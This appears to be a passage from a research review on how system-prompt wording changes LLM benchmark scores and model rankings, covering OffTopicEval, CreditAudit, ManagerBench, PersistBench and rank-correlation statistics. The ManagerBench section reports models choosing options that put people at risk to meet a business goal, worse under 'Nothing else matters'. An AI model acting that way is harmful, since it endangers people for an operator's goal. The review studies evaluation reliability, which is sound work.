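The models' refusal rates differed by as much as 78 percentage points when the prompt included only the first three sections, and by at most 29 points with the full prompt. The models evidently have very different defaults for off-topic questions, and explicit rules bring their behaviour closer together. In a gap-filling evaluation, where no such rule exists, these defaults may account for much of the difference between models.

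Expanding the prompt from one section to three also shows that a prompt's text can affect how a model handles questions the prompt doesn't mention. Gemma's refusal rate rose by almost 12 points when the prompt also described the model's role and permitted tasks, while Llama's rose by about one point. Gemma's change may have been appropriate, since a list of permitted tasks can suggest that other tasks are unwelcome. As in the study by Yang and colleagues, the instructions changed along with the text, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of wording.

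The largest changes in OffTopicEval came from adding a short reminder after the user's question, which Lei and colleagues call grounding. A reminder to "forget the above text and focus on the system prompt" raised Llama-3.3's score by 41 points, from 53.9 to 95.0, and moved it from last to first among the five open-weight models that received the reminder. A different reminder, to restate the question in its simplest form, raised Llama's score by 23 points.

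The reminder didn't help every model. Gemma-3's English score fell by almost 13 points. Mistral's Hindi score fell by almost 48 points because it then accepted only 19% of legitimate questions.

The reminder adds an instruction and places it next to the user's question instead of in the system prompt, so these changes don't show the effect of rewording a prompt. The full text also tells the model to decide whether to respond and to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No", which changes the answer format, one of the things that Messing's conditions hold fixed. The results do show that models can respond very unevenly to the same added sentences, even when an explicit rule already determines the right answer.

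### Has anyone reworded a gap-filling evaluation?

A search of research preprints from June 2025 onwards found no evaluation of unforeseen requests that tested models under several equivalent wordings of each system prompt. The search would have missed earlier work and work published elsewhere, so such a study may exist. The search did find evaluations that reworded part of a prompt or measured something else.

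*ManagerBench* (2025) tests how models acting autonomously trade off operational goals against safety. It also retests one model from each of four families on scenarios whose goals GPT-4o had paraphrased, with a sample of the paraphrases checked by hand. No score changed by more than five points, and the paper concludes that the benchmark is robust to superficial changes in wording. A five-point change could still reverse a narrow gap between two models. The retest also changed only the stated goal in each scenario, so it provides little evidence about rewording a whole system prompt.

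*AlienBench* (2026) offers contrary evidence. It measures how unusual models' outputs are, and compares its original prompt with five handwritten rewordings. One model's average score was 5.16 under the original and ranged from 5.27 to 7.97 under the others. Few pairs of wordings produced rankings that agreed closely enough to meet the paper's statistical criterion. But each model gave only ten responses per rewording, and the paper acknowledges that sampling noise may have contributed to the disagreement. Novelty is also a different goal from doing what an operator would want.

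A direct test would need two versions of each deployment, one with a rule that settles the request and one without. For example, only one version of the cookware shop's prompt would include "Help only with cookware". The evaluator would write several equivalent wordings of each version, put the same questions to each model, and grade the responses against what the operator would accept under that version. Scores should vary more across the wordings without the rule if models rely on incidental cues, and about the same or less if they rely on firm defaults.

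The evaluator would also have to account for differences in pass rate. If a model declines the wine question 99% of the time with the rule and handles it acceptably 60% of the time without it, the pass rate has much more room to vary without the rule. Comparing changes in odds as well as in percentage points would help to separate this effect from greater sensitivity to wording. Reporting results for each request would also show whether the variation came mainly from requests on which the model had no firm default.

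## How far do scores move when a system prompt is reworded, reordered or reformatted?

There is no direct test on uncovered requests, so the best evidence comes from other evaluations in which researchers changed part or all of the prompt. In most of them, a model's overall score moved by a few percentage points, but one model's score fell by more than 20 points on a single benchmark. Some of the studies that found no effect were too small to detect a moderate one. Nearly all of this evidence concerns rewording rather than reordering or reformatting.

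### Ten system prompts for the same questions

*CreditAudit* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with ten system prompts each. The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science), TruthfulQA (questions that tempt models to repeat popular misconceptions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). A program read the chosen option from each response and marked it right or wrong. Every model answered the same questions under every prompt, so differences in question difficulty can't explain a change in score.

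Song and colleagues designed the prompts as ordinary instructions an operator might give, and intended none of them to lower accuracy. One type asks for the option letter alone, and others ask the model to be concise, to be cautious and verify its answer, or to follow a strict format. The prompts don't all meet Messing's conditions for interchangeable variants, because a model told to check its work may reason for longer than one told to print a letter. The results therefore show how much scores vary across plausible system prompts for one task, probably more than they would across true paraphrases.

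For each model, Song and colleagues averaged the three benchmark scores under each prompt and calculated the standard deviation of the ten averages. The standard deviation ranged from 0.63 to 2.63 points across models. The table shows seven of the models, with each model's lowest and highest averages taken from the raw scores.

| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation across prompts | Lowest and highest score |
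|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 70.8 | 0.63 | 69.7 – 71.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.1 | 0.72 | 78.7 – 81.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.3 | 1.43 | 60.3 – 64.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 66.8 | 1.51 | 64.3 – 69.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.2 | 2.04 | 49.7 – 55.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 54.8 | 2.25 | 50.0 – 57.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.3 | 2.63 | 63.3 – 70.3 |

Scores on single benchmarks moved more than the three-benchmark averages, where rises and falls can cancel. Seed-1.6-Flash, the steadiest model overall, scored from 66% to 75% on TruthfulQA. The largest standard deviation on any benchmark was 11.07 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on MMLU-Pro. That model scored 51% and 45% with two of the ten prompts and between 71% and 77% with the other eight. Without those two prompts, the standard deviation is only 1.8 points.

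Flash-Lite scored above its own average with both of these prompt types on GPQA and TruthfulQA, and no other model's score fell nearly as far on MMLU-Pro. Song and colleagues don't report whether Flash-Lite chose wrong options or answered in a form that the program misread.

Much of the smaller variation may be chance. The paper describes no repeated runs, and its fluctuation figure doesn't subtract sampling noise. Every benchmark score is a whole percentage, which suggests 100 questions per benchmark. If a model were equally likely to get each question right, chance alone would give its overall score a standard deviation of about 2.6 points for most of these models. This is an upper limit, and the true noise is probably well below it because real models answer many questions the same way every time. Still, none of the 13 overall figures clearly exceeds the limit. Flash-Lite's collapse on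 MMLU-Pro does exceed the limit for a single benchmark, which is about five points.

Song and colleagues assign models credit grades for steadiness, from AAA for the steadiest quarter to BBB for the least steady. They advise operators of high-stakes systems to choose a high grade first, then the highest-scoring model within it. But the grades are relative, so about a quarter of the models would receive each one even if all the differences in steadiness were noise.

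Averaged over all 13 models, the raw scores for the ten types of prompt ranged from 60.3 to 62.7, and nine of them were within about one point of each other. Song and colleagues conclude that no prompt raised or lowered scores across the board. On these tasks, at least, the choice of a shared template seems to have had little overall effect on scores, although it could still have suited some models better than others.

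### Rewording an operator's goal

*ManagerBench* is closer to gap-filling because it paraphrased an operator's instruction. The system prompt gives a model a business goal, such as maximizing a farm's crop yield, and describes a situation. The user's message offers two options, one that meets the goal but puts people at risk and one that protects them at some cost to the business. A control set replaces the people with cheap furniture, so a model can't do well just by avoiding every kind of damage.

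GPT-4o's paraphrases of the goals barely changed most results. The table gives each model's original score and the change after paraphrasing, in percentage points.

| Model | Avoided harm to people | Change | Met the goal at furniture's expense | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.9 | −0.2 | 98.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0 | +5.0 | 84.6 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 88.7 | −0.1 | 41.5 | +0.1 |
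| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9 | +0.2 | 12.9 | +1.1 |

The researchers didn't rerun the original prompts to measure how much scores vary when the prompt stays the same. But with 1,428 scenarios in the first set, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points, even if Gemini's choices were as unpredictable as possible. Gemini's five-point change is therefore probably more than noise, although a change that large is more likely to appear by chance among eight comparisons than in a single one.

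In the same benchmark, adding an instruction could move scores much more. When the researchers inserted "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters", Gemini's rate of avoiding harm fell from 56% to below 1%. GPT-4o's rate fell by 35 percentage points, that of GPT-5 at low effort by nine and Claude Sonnet 4's by six. Because this is a new instruction rather than a rewording, some of the change in behaviour may be justified, even if the result is undesirable.

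### Whole prompts in three companies' styles

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, changed the entire system prompt. They studied assistants with long-term memory, which keep facts about a user between conversations by placing them in the system prompt. The benchmark tests whether a model brings an irrelevant fact into its response, endorses a belief because the user holds it, or fails to use a fact that would help. Models respond in free text, and another model grades the responses.

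Pulipaka and colleagues ran their main experiments with a system prompt based on ChatGPT's, then retested five models with prompts modelled on those of Gemini and Claude, after cutting instructions unrelated to the benchmark. They found "no systematic impact". The largest change was 12 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misused irrelevant facts in 38% of cases with the ChatGPT-style prompt and 50% with the Claude-style one. Several other rates rose or fell by ten points.

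Each rate came from only 50 cases, so a 12-point change means six cases. Under the most cautious assumption, failure rates near 50% would have to differ by about 20 points between two prompts to stand out clearly from chance. Comparing the same cases under both prompts could reveal a somewhat smaller difference. Even then, the experiment would rule out little more than a very large common effect, and it would miss many shifts large enough to matter to a buyer.

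The scoring rule also hides some of the movement. For misused facts and endorsed beliefs, a case counts as a failure if any of three responses fails. Suppose a new prompt cut the chance of failure in a single response from 90% to 70%. If the three responses were independent, the reported rate would drop only from 99.9% to 97.3%. Three of the five models endorsed users' beliefs in 100% of cases with the original prompt, so their unchanged or nearly unchanged rates are weak evidence of how sensitive they are to the prompt.

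A separate check paraphrased users' questions and left the system prompt unchanged, again with 50 cases. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of misusing facts rose from 68% to 76%, Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 70% to 64%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 36% to 34%. Pulipaka and colleagues read these results as evidence that the failures don't depend on surface wording. The sample is too small to show that paraphrasing moves scores by less than, say, five points.

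### Paraphrases with repeated responses

The paraphrase check by Li and colleagues handles chance variation best. Each model gave four responses to each of the 262 accepted rewrites, and the confidence intervals allow for the fact that many prompts were variations on the same 34 physical situations. The rate of attending first to the low-risk person or animal fell by 3.0 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro (95% interval −6.3 to +0.3) and by 1.1 for Kimi K3 (−5.6 to +3.8), and rose by 2.1 for GLM 5.3 Flash (−4.8 to +9.1). The largest change was a fall of 5.6 points for Jev 1.13, which returns a structured choice instead of writing text.

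"No reliable shift" therefore means something different for each model. The experiment could have detected a change of a little over three points in DeepSeek but would probably have missed a change of five or six points in GLM. A small flaw in the comparison is that GPT-5.6 Terra labelled the free-text responses to the rewrites, whereas other models had labelled most of those to the originals, so part of a shift could reflect the change of grader. That can't explain Jev's result, because nobody had to interpret its answers.

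These results concern users' questions only. The system prompt never varied from the single sentence "Answer the user's question".

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined whether models that change strategy partway through a mathematics problem reach better answers. It found that such changes were rare and seldom helped, and reports that this held across different prompts, though accuracy itself could still have changed with the prompt. The main experiments collected eight responses to each of 500 problems in the MATH-500 set, which would be enough sampling to find smaller effects of wording. If an evaluator ran two wordings at that scale, with a model that solves about 35% of the problems, a difference of roughly two points would stand out from chance.

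The table compares the four studies that report shifts. The last column gives the smallest difference between two wordings that would clearly exceed chance. For Li and colleagues, this figure comes from the intervals for the three models that write text. For the other studies, it is an upper limit that assumes responses are as unpredictable as the scores allow.

| Study | Text changed | Sample for each wording | Largest shift | Shift that would stand out |
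|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Whole system prompt | 300 questions, apparently | 7.7 points between the best and worst of ten | About 7 points |
| *ManagerBench* | Operator's goal | 1,428 scenarios about harm to people | 5.0 points | About 4 points |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Whole system prompt | 50 cases of each kind | 12 points | About 20 points |
| Li and colleagues | User's question | 1,048 responses | 5.6 points | 3 to 7 points |

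### Order and layout

None of these four studies reordered an operator's sentences without rewording them, so they can't show what reordering does by itself. The nearest evidence is from Li and colleagues, whose paraphrases could change the order of the facts in a question. In the example they print, the original mentions the dog before the watercolour and the paraphrase reverses that order, but both list the two possible actions in the same order. The small average shifts therefore reflect some reordering mixed with rewording, but only of facts in a question.

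Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which rearranging the answer options of a multiple-choice question changed models' scores, and *ManagerBench* randomizes which option comes first to guard against this. Instructions differ from answer options, though, because a model that gives more weight to an operator's first instruction may be making a reasonable guess about priorities rather than showing a bias towards a position.

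Reordering is nonetheless the easiest of the three changes to test cleanly. The four sentences of the cookware prompt can appear in 24 orders, and a new employee would probably follow nearly all of them the same way. An evaluator would only have to remove orders that break a reference or change which rule seems to take priority, and wouldn't need a model to write the variants or judges to compare synonyms.

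In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied layout details such as separators, capital letters and spacing while keeping a prompt's content the same. Accuracy differed by as much as 76 points between formats for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model that is now several generations old. This was the largest gap found and does not describe prompts in general, though people often quote it as if it did. The prompts taught a task through a few worked examples, and the layout of such examples helps to show the model what to do next.

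The later results suggest that gaps of that size are no longer typical when a capable model receives its task in plain sentences. However, Flash-Lite's loss of more than 20 points on one benchmark shows that a newer model's score can still drop sharply with an ordinary-looking prompt. Because the prompts in *CreditAudit* and *PersistBench* differ in content as well as appearance, the results don't show how much a score changes when the same system prompt is formatted as plain paragraphs, a Markdown list or text between XML tags.

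### Why the sizes differ

How far scores move depends a good deal on whether a change rewords the prompt or adds a new instruction. On the same scenarios, paraphrasing an operator's goal moved Gemini's score by five points, while telling the model that nothing else mattered moved it by 55. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also added an instruction, telling models to reconsider when their first attempt showed high uncertainty, which raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.4 points. Prompts that ask for caution or brevity, as some in *CreditAudit* do, fall somewhere between paraphrases and new instructions.

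In some studies, the effects of wording were also more likely to cancel out. *ManagerBench* and Li and colleagues rewrote each item separately, so a paraphrase that made a harmful choice more likely in one scenario could offset one that made it less likely in another. If rewording changed 10% of a model's choices from harmless to harmful and another 10% from harmful to harmless, the average score would stay the same even though a fifth of the choices had changed. Song and colleagues instead applied one prompt to a whole benchmark, so any effect of that prompt on a given model would add up across the questions.

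This matters for gap-filling evaluations, which have far fewer system prompts than *ManagerBench* has scenarios. Suppose that rewording shifts a model's score on each deployment by about nine points in a random direction, roughly the variation that Yang and colleagues found for unstated requirements. The average would typically shift by about two points over 20 deployments, but by only about a quarter of a point over 1,428 separate scenarios. A large benchmark's average can therefore change little even when rewording substantially changes how a model behaves under a particular operator's prompt.

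How far a score moves also depends on where it starts. In *ManagerBench*, Qwen3-8B nearly always chose the harmful option and Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always avoided it, and neither moved by even one point when the goal was about people. Gemini, which split its choices almost evenly, moved most. This fits the earlier argument that a firm default keeps a score stable. But the starting rate can't fully explain the differences, because GPT-5 met its goal in 41.5% of the furniture scenarios and moved by only a tenth of a point. A rate in the middle can mean that a model could go either way in most scenarios, or that it consistently chooses one option in some scenarios and the other option in the rest. Running each scenario several times would distinguish these cases.

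When a program accepts only a single letter, a system prompt that changes how the model presents its answer can cause a correct choice to be marked wrong. Similar formatting failures occurred when Messing's fifth prompt lacked an answer instruction and when Qwen2.5-7B's JSON lacked list brackets. Free-text responses avoid this problem but need a grader, whose verdicts may also change with the prompt.

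Newer models' scores may vary less, but neither age nor size reliably predicts how much scores vary. Llama-3-8B, the oldest and smallest model in *CreditAudit*, had one of the larger standard deviations, at 2.09 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the smallest. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, varied the most. GLM-4.5-Air varied more than the larger GLM-4.5, while Seed-1.6-Flash varied less than Seed-1.6. The standard deviations also include noise, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret. All 13 models date from 2024 or 2025, so an evaluator testing current models would need new measurements.

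### What carries over to uncovered requests

The *ManagerBench* result is probably the best guide to the effect of paraphrasing an operator's instruction. Its system prompt states what the business wants but leaves open how far the model should pursue it when people might be hurt. The cookware prompt similarly leaves open how far an assistant for pans should go in discussing wine. But *ManagerBench* has two labelled options and a fixed right answer, while the cookware assistant can name a wine, refuse, or write an essay. Wording can therefore affect the cookware assistant's replies in more ways, such as by changing their length, and a strict grader would count some of those changes as failures.

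*PersistBench* is the closest in form to an evaluation of requests the operator did not foresee. Models write open-ended responses, and graders judge whether each response used information in the system prompt appropriately. Evaluators can reasonably conclude that serious failures remain when system prompts are written in the styles of three companies. They shouldn't expect the same failure rates in their own tests, because each rate is based on only 50 cases and each case is scored by the worst of three responses.

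The overall variation in *CreditAudit* is less informative about uncovered requests, because a science question, unlike the wine question, has the same right answer whatever the operator wants. The Flash-Lite result is still relevant because it shows that a model can look stable under most prompts and fail badly under two, so an evaluator who tried only one or two wordings might miss the problem.

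Faithfully paraphrasing every system prompt in an evaluation with many deployments seems more likely to shift the average score by a few points than by tens of points. An eight-point drop like model A's in the invented example would exceed every overall shift in the table except the one based on 50 cases. Such a drop is more plausible if the evaluation has few deployments, if the rewrite adds cues about what the operator wants, or if it gives every prompt a new layout that a particular model handles poorly. The layout effect is the least tested of these, and adding more deployments in the same layout would not reduce it.

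## Do models change places when the wording changes?

Models change places only when a new wording helps or hurts some of them more than others, so even a large shift in one model's score is weak evidence of how stable the ranking is.

### Why ranks can hold while scores move

The invented scores below extend the earlier example. Models A, B and C take the same evaluation under three equivalent wordings of the whole set of system prompts.

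| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 79 | 78 |
| B | 74 | 69 | 70 | 71 |
| C | 71 | 66 | 73 | 70 |
| Average | 75 | 70 | 74 | 73 |

Every model scores five points lower under wording 2 than under wording 1, so their order stays the same. Under wording 3, the uneven rewrite from the earlier example, C overtakes B.

Part of each score comes from how good the model is overall, and part from how easy the wording is for all the models. What remains is the model-by-wording interaction:

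interaction = score − model's average − wording's average + overall average

The interaction for B under wording 3 is 70 − 71 − 74 + 73 = −2. For C it is +2, and for A it is zero. Subtracting C's score from B's cancels the general effect of the wording, because both scores contain it. This leaves B's average lead of one point and the two interactions, which gives 1 − 2 − 2 = −3, so C leads by three points under wording 3.

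Generalizability theory, a statistical framework for working out how reliable scores are, treats rankings the same way. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies it to rankings averaged over six benchmarks, and counts variation between benchmarks as error only where it affects models differently. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) does the same for test questions and graders.

For two models to swap places, the interaction also has to be larger than the gap between them. A's lead over C falls from nine points under wording 1 to six under wording 3, and A still comes first. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result. Few models kept stable scores when the researchers paraphrased benchmark questions, but the ranking stayed largely the same.

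### Measuring agreement between rankings

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. It is the number of pairs in the same order under both wordings minus the number in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Wordings 1 and 3 agree on A over B and A over C but disagree on B and C, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. Wordings 1 and 2 rank the models in the same order, so tau is 1. A complete reversal would give −1. A variant called tau-b adjusts for ties.

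Spearman's rho uses the distance each model moves. If d is a model's change in rank and K is the number of models,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (K × (K² − 1))

Between wordings 1 and 3, B and C each move one place, so rho is 1 − 6 × 2 / (3 × 8) = 0.5. Averaged over the three pairs of wordings, tau is 0.56 and rho is 0.67.

An evaluator can also report the share of wordings under which one model beats another. Unlike the other two numbers, this share shows which models are at risk of swapping places. A beats B and C under all three wordings, while B beats C under two of three, so only a buyer choosing between B and C would need to consider the wording.

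Tau and rho also depend on how many models are in the ranking. One swap between neighbours lowers rho from 1 to 0.5 with three models, 0.8 with four and 0.94 with six. A swap between models a tenth of a point apart also lowers both measures as much as a swap between models ten points apart.

### The case for instability

Mizrahi and colleagues made the best-known case that rankings are unstable. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, using about 6.5 million instances. Most of the evidence comes from 16 open models on 25 tasks, with an average of 175 to 240 validated paraphrases of each task's instruction. The other 14 tasks had 7 to 12 handwritten paraphrases each. They ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models.

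Kendall's W summarizes agreement across all the paraphrases of a task, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. With this many wordings, W is almost the same as the average rho. For the invented table above, W is 0.78. On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On 15 harder tasks, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. In 15 of these 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases produced rankings with a negative tau, meaning that more pairs of models switched order than kept it. T0pp ranked first of 11 models under one paraphrase and ninth under another.

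The negative taus are weak evidence that rankings are generally unstable, because Mizrahi and colleagues reported the worst pairs of paraphrases, and a task with 175 paraphrases has about 15,000 pairs. Each paraphrase was also tested on only 100 questions, so chance alone would have reordered models with similar scores. The low values of W are stronger evidence because they cover all the paraphrases. But the open models were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and are now several generations old.

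Newer models also change places. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small changes to benchmark questions, including typos, stray quotation marks and paraphrases. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. But that figure includes cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places, and the average rank correlation ranged from about 0.63 to 0.96, depending on the change. Each result also came from a single run, so some swaps may be noise.

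Paraphrasing lowered scores much less than typos did for most of the models that Romanou and colleagues tested, but the effect varied between models. On average over six benchmarks, the most harmful type of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 0.4 points and that of GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, by about 5.7. A difference that large could erase a five-point lead for GPT-5.

In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six embedding models, the kind that produced the similarity scores described earlier, on 11 datasets with about 40 prompts each. They report that they could put any of the six models first by choosing the prompts, including the one that normally came last.

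Kostiuk and Enevoldsen gave the favoured model its best prompt on each dataset and every rival its worst. They call the result an upper bound on how far someone could manipulate a ranking. An evaluator who gives every model the same wording could not produce this result. When Kostiuk and Enevoldsen optimized only one model's prompts and left the others at their defaults, the changes were much smaller. In their resampled results, the same two models kept the top two places whichever model had the optimized prompts.

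This is weak evidence about assistants for other reasons too. The embedding models had at most 0.6 billion parameters, and the prompts averaged about eight words. Three of the six models used the same default prompt for every dataset, a request to represent a sentence "for searching relevant passages", even when the task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews. A prompt suited to the task could easily do better. Embedding models don't write responses or decide whether an operator would want them to help, so we can learn little from the study about how a shop assistant would treat a question about wine.

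### Are the reversals an artefact of scoring?

Some of the largest swings that Mizrahi and colleagues found look suspicious. They asked text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, which of two words rhymes with a third. Replacing a comma with a colon in the question raised the model's accuracy from 8% to 85%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the 8% suggests that the model often answered in a form the scoring script didn't accept.

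Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this kind of problem explains much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies. They point out that developers train chat models on instructions in many phrasings, so such strong sensitivity to a new phrasing would be surprising. But the earlier studies usually scored models by rigid rules. Some extracted an answer by matching a text pattern, which can miss a correct answer phrased another way. Others compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the answer options, without reading any response. With the second method, changing the option labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

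To test the explanation, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the models by the usual rules, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each response matched the correct answer in meaning. Under the usual rules, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini graded the responses, the standard deviation was half a point.

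Rankings also became steadier. The table shows the average rho between templates for the same four open models under each method on the multiple-choice benchmarks. The last column shows the grader's result for all seven models.

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring, four models | Model grader, four models | Model grader, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
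| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rules could already recognize equivalent mathematical expressions, and rho was 0.96 with either grading method. This supports the view that the trouble comes from crude rules rather than from rules in general. Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of responses, and the human grades closely matched the model grader's.

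Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) provide some independent support in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*. They measured how much the accuracy gap between two models changed across five wordings. On questions about graphs (networks of points and links), the gap typically moved by 25 points when they took each model's answer from the probabilities at the first position of its response, but by only five when they read the answer after a line marked for it. The same correction made almost no difference on questions about molecules or music.

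The objection therefore explains much of the older evidence, but not all of the sensitivity. In the human check by Hua and colleagues, all 12 templates led to the same verdict for only 73% of questions overall and 52% on GPQA Diamond. On the other questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. These changes partly cancel out in an average score, which is one reason the averages moved so little.

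The seven-model results also make the grader look somewhat better than it is. On GPQA Diamond, adding three proprietary models raised rho from 0.50 to 0.90, though the grading method hadn't changed. This is probably because the proprietary models scored well above the open ones, so most of the added pairs were too far apart to swap places.

### The same artefact in gap-filling scores

A gap-filling evaluation should suffer less from this problem, because a person or model judges each free-text response. The grader can give "a Rioja would go nicely" and "try a glass of Rioja" the same score, so a wording that only changes how the model phrases its suggestion shouldn't affect the result. However, Hua and colleagues' grader had a correct answer to compare with each response, which a gap-filling grader lacks. Subasic and colleagues found that rewording a grader's own instructions can also change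 the models' ranking.

There is little evidence from open-ended tasks. Hua and colleagues report an average rho of 0.81 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with free-text answers. The rankings in *AlienBench* were noisy, but they agreed better than chance in most comparisons between wordings.

An evaluator can also reintroduce rigid scoring by using keywords to detect refusals. A simple program might count a response as a refusal if it contains "I can't help with" or "I'm sorry". It would miss the refusal in "That's one for your wine merchant, but I can tell you how to clean the casserole" and wrongly flag "I'm sorry to say I'm no sommelier, but a Rioja would suit." Such errors could affect gap-filling rankings, though no study in this literature appears to have measured by how much.

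Suppose an operator would want the assistant to decline 40 of 100 requests, and model B declines all 40 under two equivalent wordings. Under the first, it always says "I can't help with that." Under the second, it adopts the prompt's friendlier tone and declines ten of the requests in words that the scoring program doesn't recognize. B's score falls by ten points although its decisions haven't changed. If model C uses the same stock refusal under both wordings, its score doesn't change and it may rank above B. The error appears in the results as a model-by-wording interaction, and adding more requests of the same kind won't remove it. Comparing the program's labels with a person's, separately for each model and wording, would reveal it.

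### Reversals that rigid scoring doesn't explain

Rankings can also change when the scoring rule exactly matches the instruction. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer simple questions in a set number of words and used a program to count the words. They compared 11 models on 100 tasks, with three responses to each task under each wording.

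The baseline instruction was "Answer using exactly eight words", though some tasks used other numbers. Under five negative rewordings, between 7% and 24% of the pairs of models swapped places, and the rank correlation with the baseline (Kendall's tau-b) ranged from 0.84 down to 0.51. The ranking changed most under "Use no word count except eight". Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took first place, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third.

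That sentence is awkward enough to confuse a person, but 13% of pairs also swapped under "Your answer should have no length other than eight words", which all five human annotators agreed requires exactly eight. Few operators would write either sentence in a system prompt, but in a separate comparison of nine models, an ordinary rewording, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight", lowered the pass rate from 55% to 37%.

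Counting words is a narrow skill, and Zhan and colleagues used no system prompt, so their figures shouldn't be applied to gap-filling. The program also counted headings and labels as words, so it may have failed some responses that a person would accept. Still, their results show that replacing a crude scoring rule with an exact one doesn't guarantee a stable ranking.

Experiments by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show one way that wording can change models' behaviour and therefore their ranking. They tested six open models under the same five wordings, with and without tools, which were small programs that could, for example, count the atoms in a molecule. They counted a pair of models as reversed only if each led the other by more than five points under at least one wording. Without tools, none of the 15 pairs reversed in any subject, but with tools, four reversed on music questions, four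 on molecules and two on mathematics.

The tools gave the same reports under every wording, but the models didn't always use them. When asked for the number of heavy atoms in one molecule, Qwen3-8B called the atom-counting tool under four wordings and was right each time. Under the fifth, it counted the atoms itself and got the wrong answer. When the researchers put the tool's report directly in the prompt, the model was right under all five. Across the molecule questions, models were right at least 97% of the time when they called a tool, so their scores depended mostly on how often they called one.

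Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the decision to call a tool explained the remaining sensitivity. They had predicted that answers their program couldn't read would explain it. For some models, much of the effect came from a phrase about the answer's format. On the graph questions, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool nearly every time under one wording and less than a third of the time under another. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers replaced each wording's request for a letter as the answer with the same closing sentence.

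This resembles gap-filling, in that the cookware assistant has to decide whether to help with the wine question before the quality of its advice matters. The instruction "Keep answers short" doesn't cover wine, but one model might take it as a reason to decline while another just writes a shorter suggestion. Changing the emphasis of that line could then lower one model's score without affecting the other's. No one has tested this on requests the system prompt doesn't cover, so the mechanism is still a guess.

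The results with tools also depend heavily on the set-up. In the main experiment, the models called tools by writing lines of plain text. The researchers retested three of the models with their built-in format for calling tools. On molecules, the plain-text format had made the gap between models more sensitive to wording in 10 of 12 comparisons, but this extra sensitivity disappeared with the built-in format. Five wordings are also a small sample. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski resampled the wordings as well as the questions, only 6 of 37 such increases in sensitivity on molecules could still be distinguished from chance. A buyer who picked the best model under one wording would have lost only about three points of accuracy on music under the other four, and less than one point elsewhere.

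### When is a ranking fragile?

Small differences between models' scores are the easiest warning sign to check. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of 15 models for the German public sector, found that changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by about 14% of the distance between the best and worst models. Some models still moved by as many as seven places, because those in the middle had nearly equal scores. The strong models stayed ahead of the weak ones under every prompt. A gap-filling evaluation with a similar pattern could support the claim that a strong model is much better than a weak one, but not a claim about which of two models in the middle is better.

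The size of the interaction matters just as much. It is likely to be large when an evaluation includes both models with firm defaults and models that rely on cues in the prompt, since a new layout may change only the latter's scores. The scores of two models that respond to the same cues in the same way would rise and fall together, even if both changed a great deal.

The interaction between model and wording averages out more as the number of deployments grows. Suppose one model scores higher than another on average over all equivalent wordings. An evaluator picks one wording at random for each deployment, and the interaction raises or lowers each model's score on each deployment independently. If s is the standard deviation of the interaction for one model on one deployment, the observed average lead over n deployments has a standard deviation of s × √(2/n). The table gives the chance that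 the worse model scores higher, assuming normally distributed errors and ignoring sampling noise.

| Average lead | Interaction (s) | 5 deployments | 20 deployments | 80 deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3 points | 15% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 2 points | 9 points | 36% | 24% | 8% |
| 6 points | 3 points | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 6 points | 9 points | 15% | 2% | under 0.1% |

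The interaction between faithful paraphrases is probably smaller than the rough nine-point figure taken earlier from Yang and colleagues, partly because that figure includes shifts that all the models may have shared. Even so, with 20 deployments, a two-point lead could be unreliable, though a six-point lead would usually hold. Two points is about the gap between the two strongest models in the main OffTopicEval comparison.

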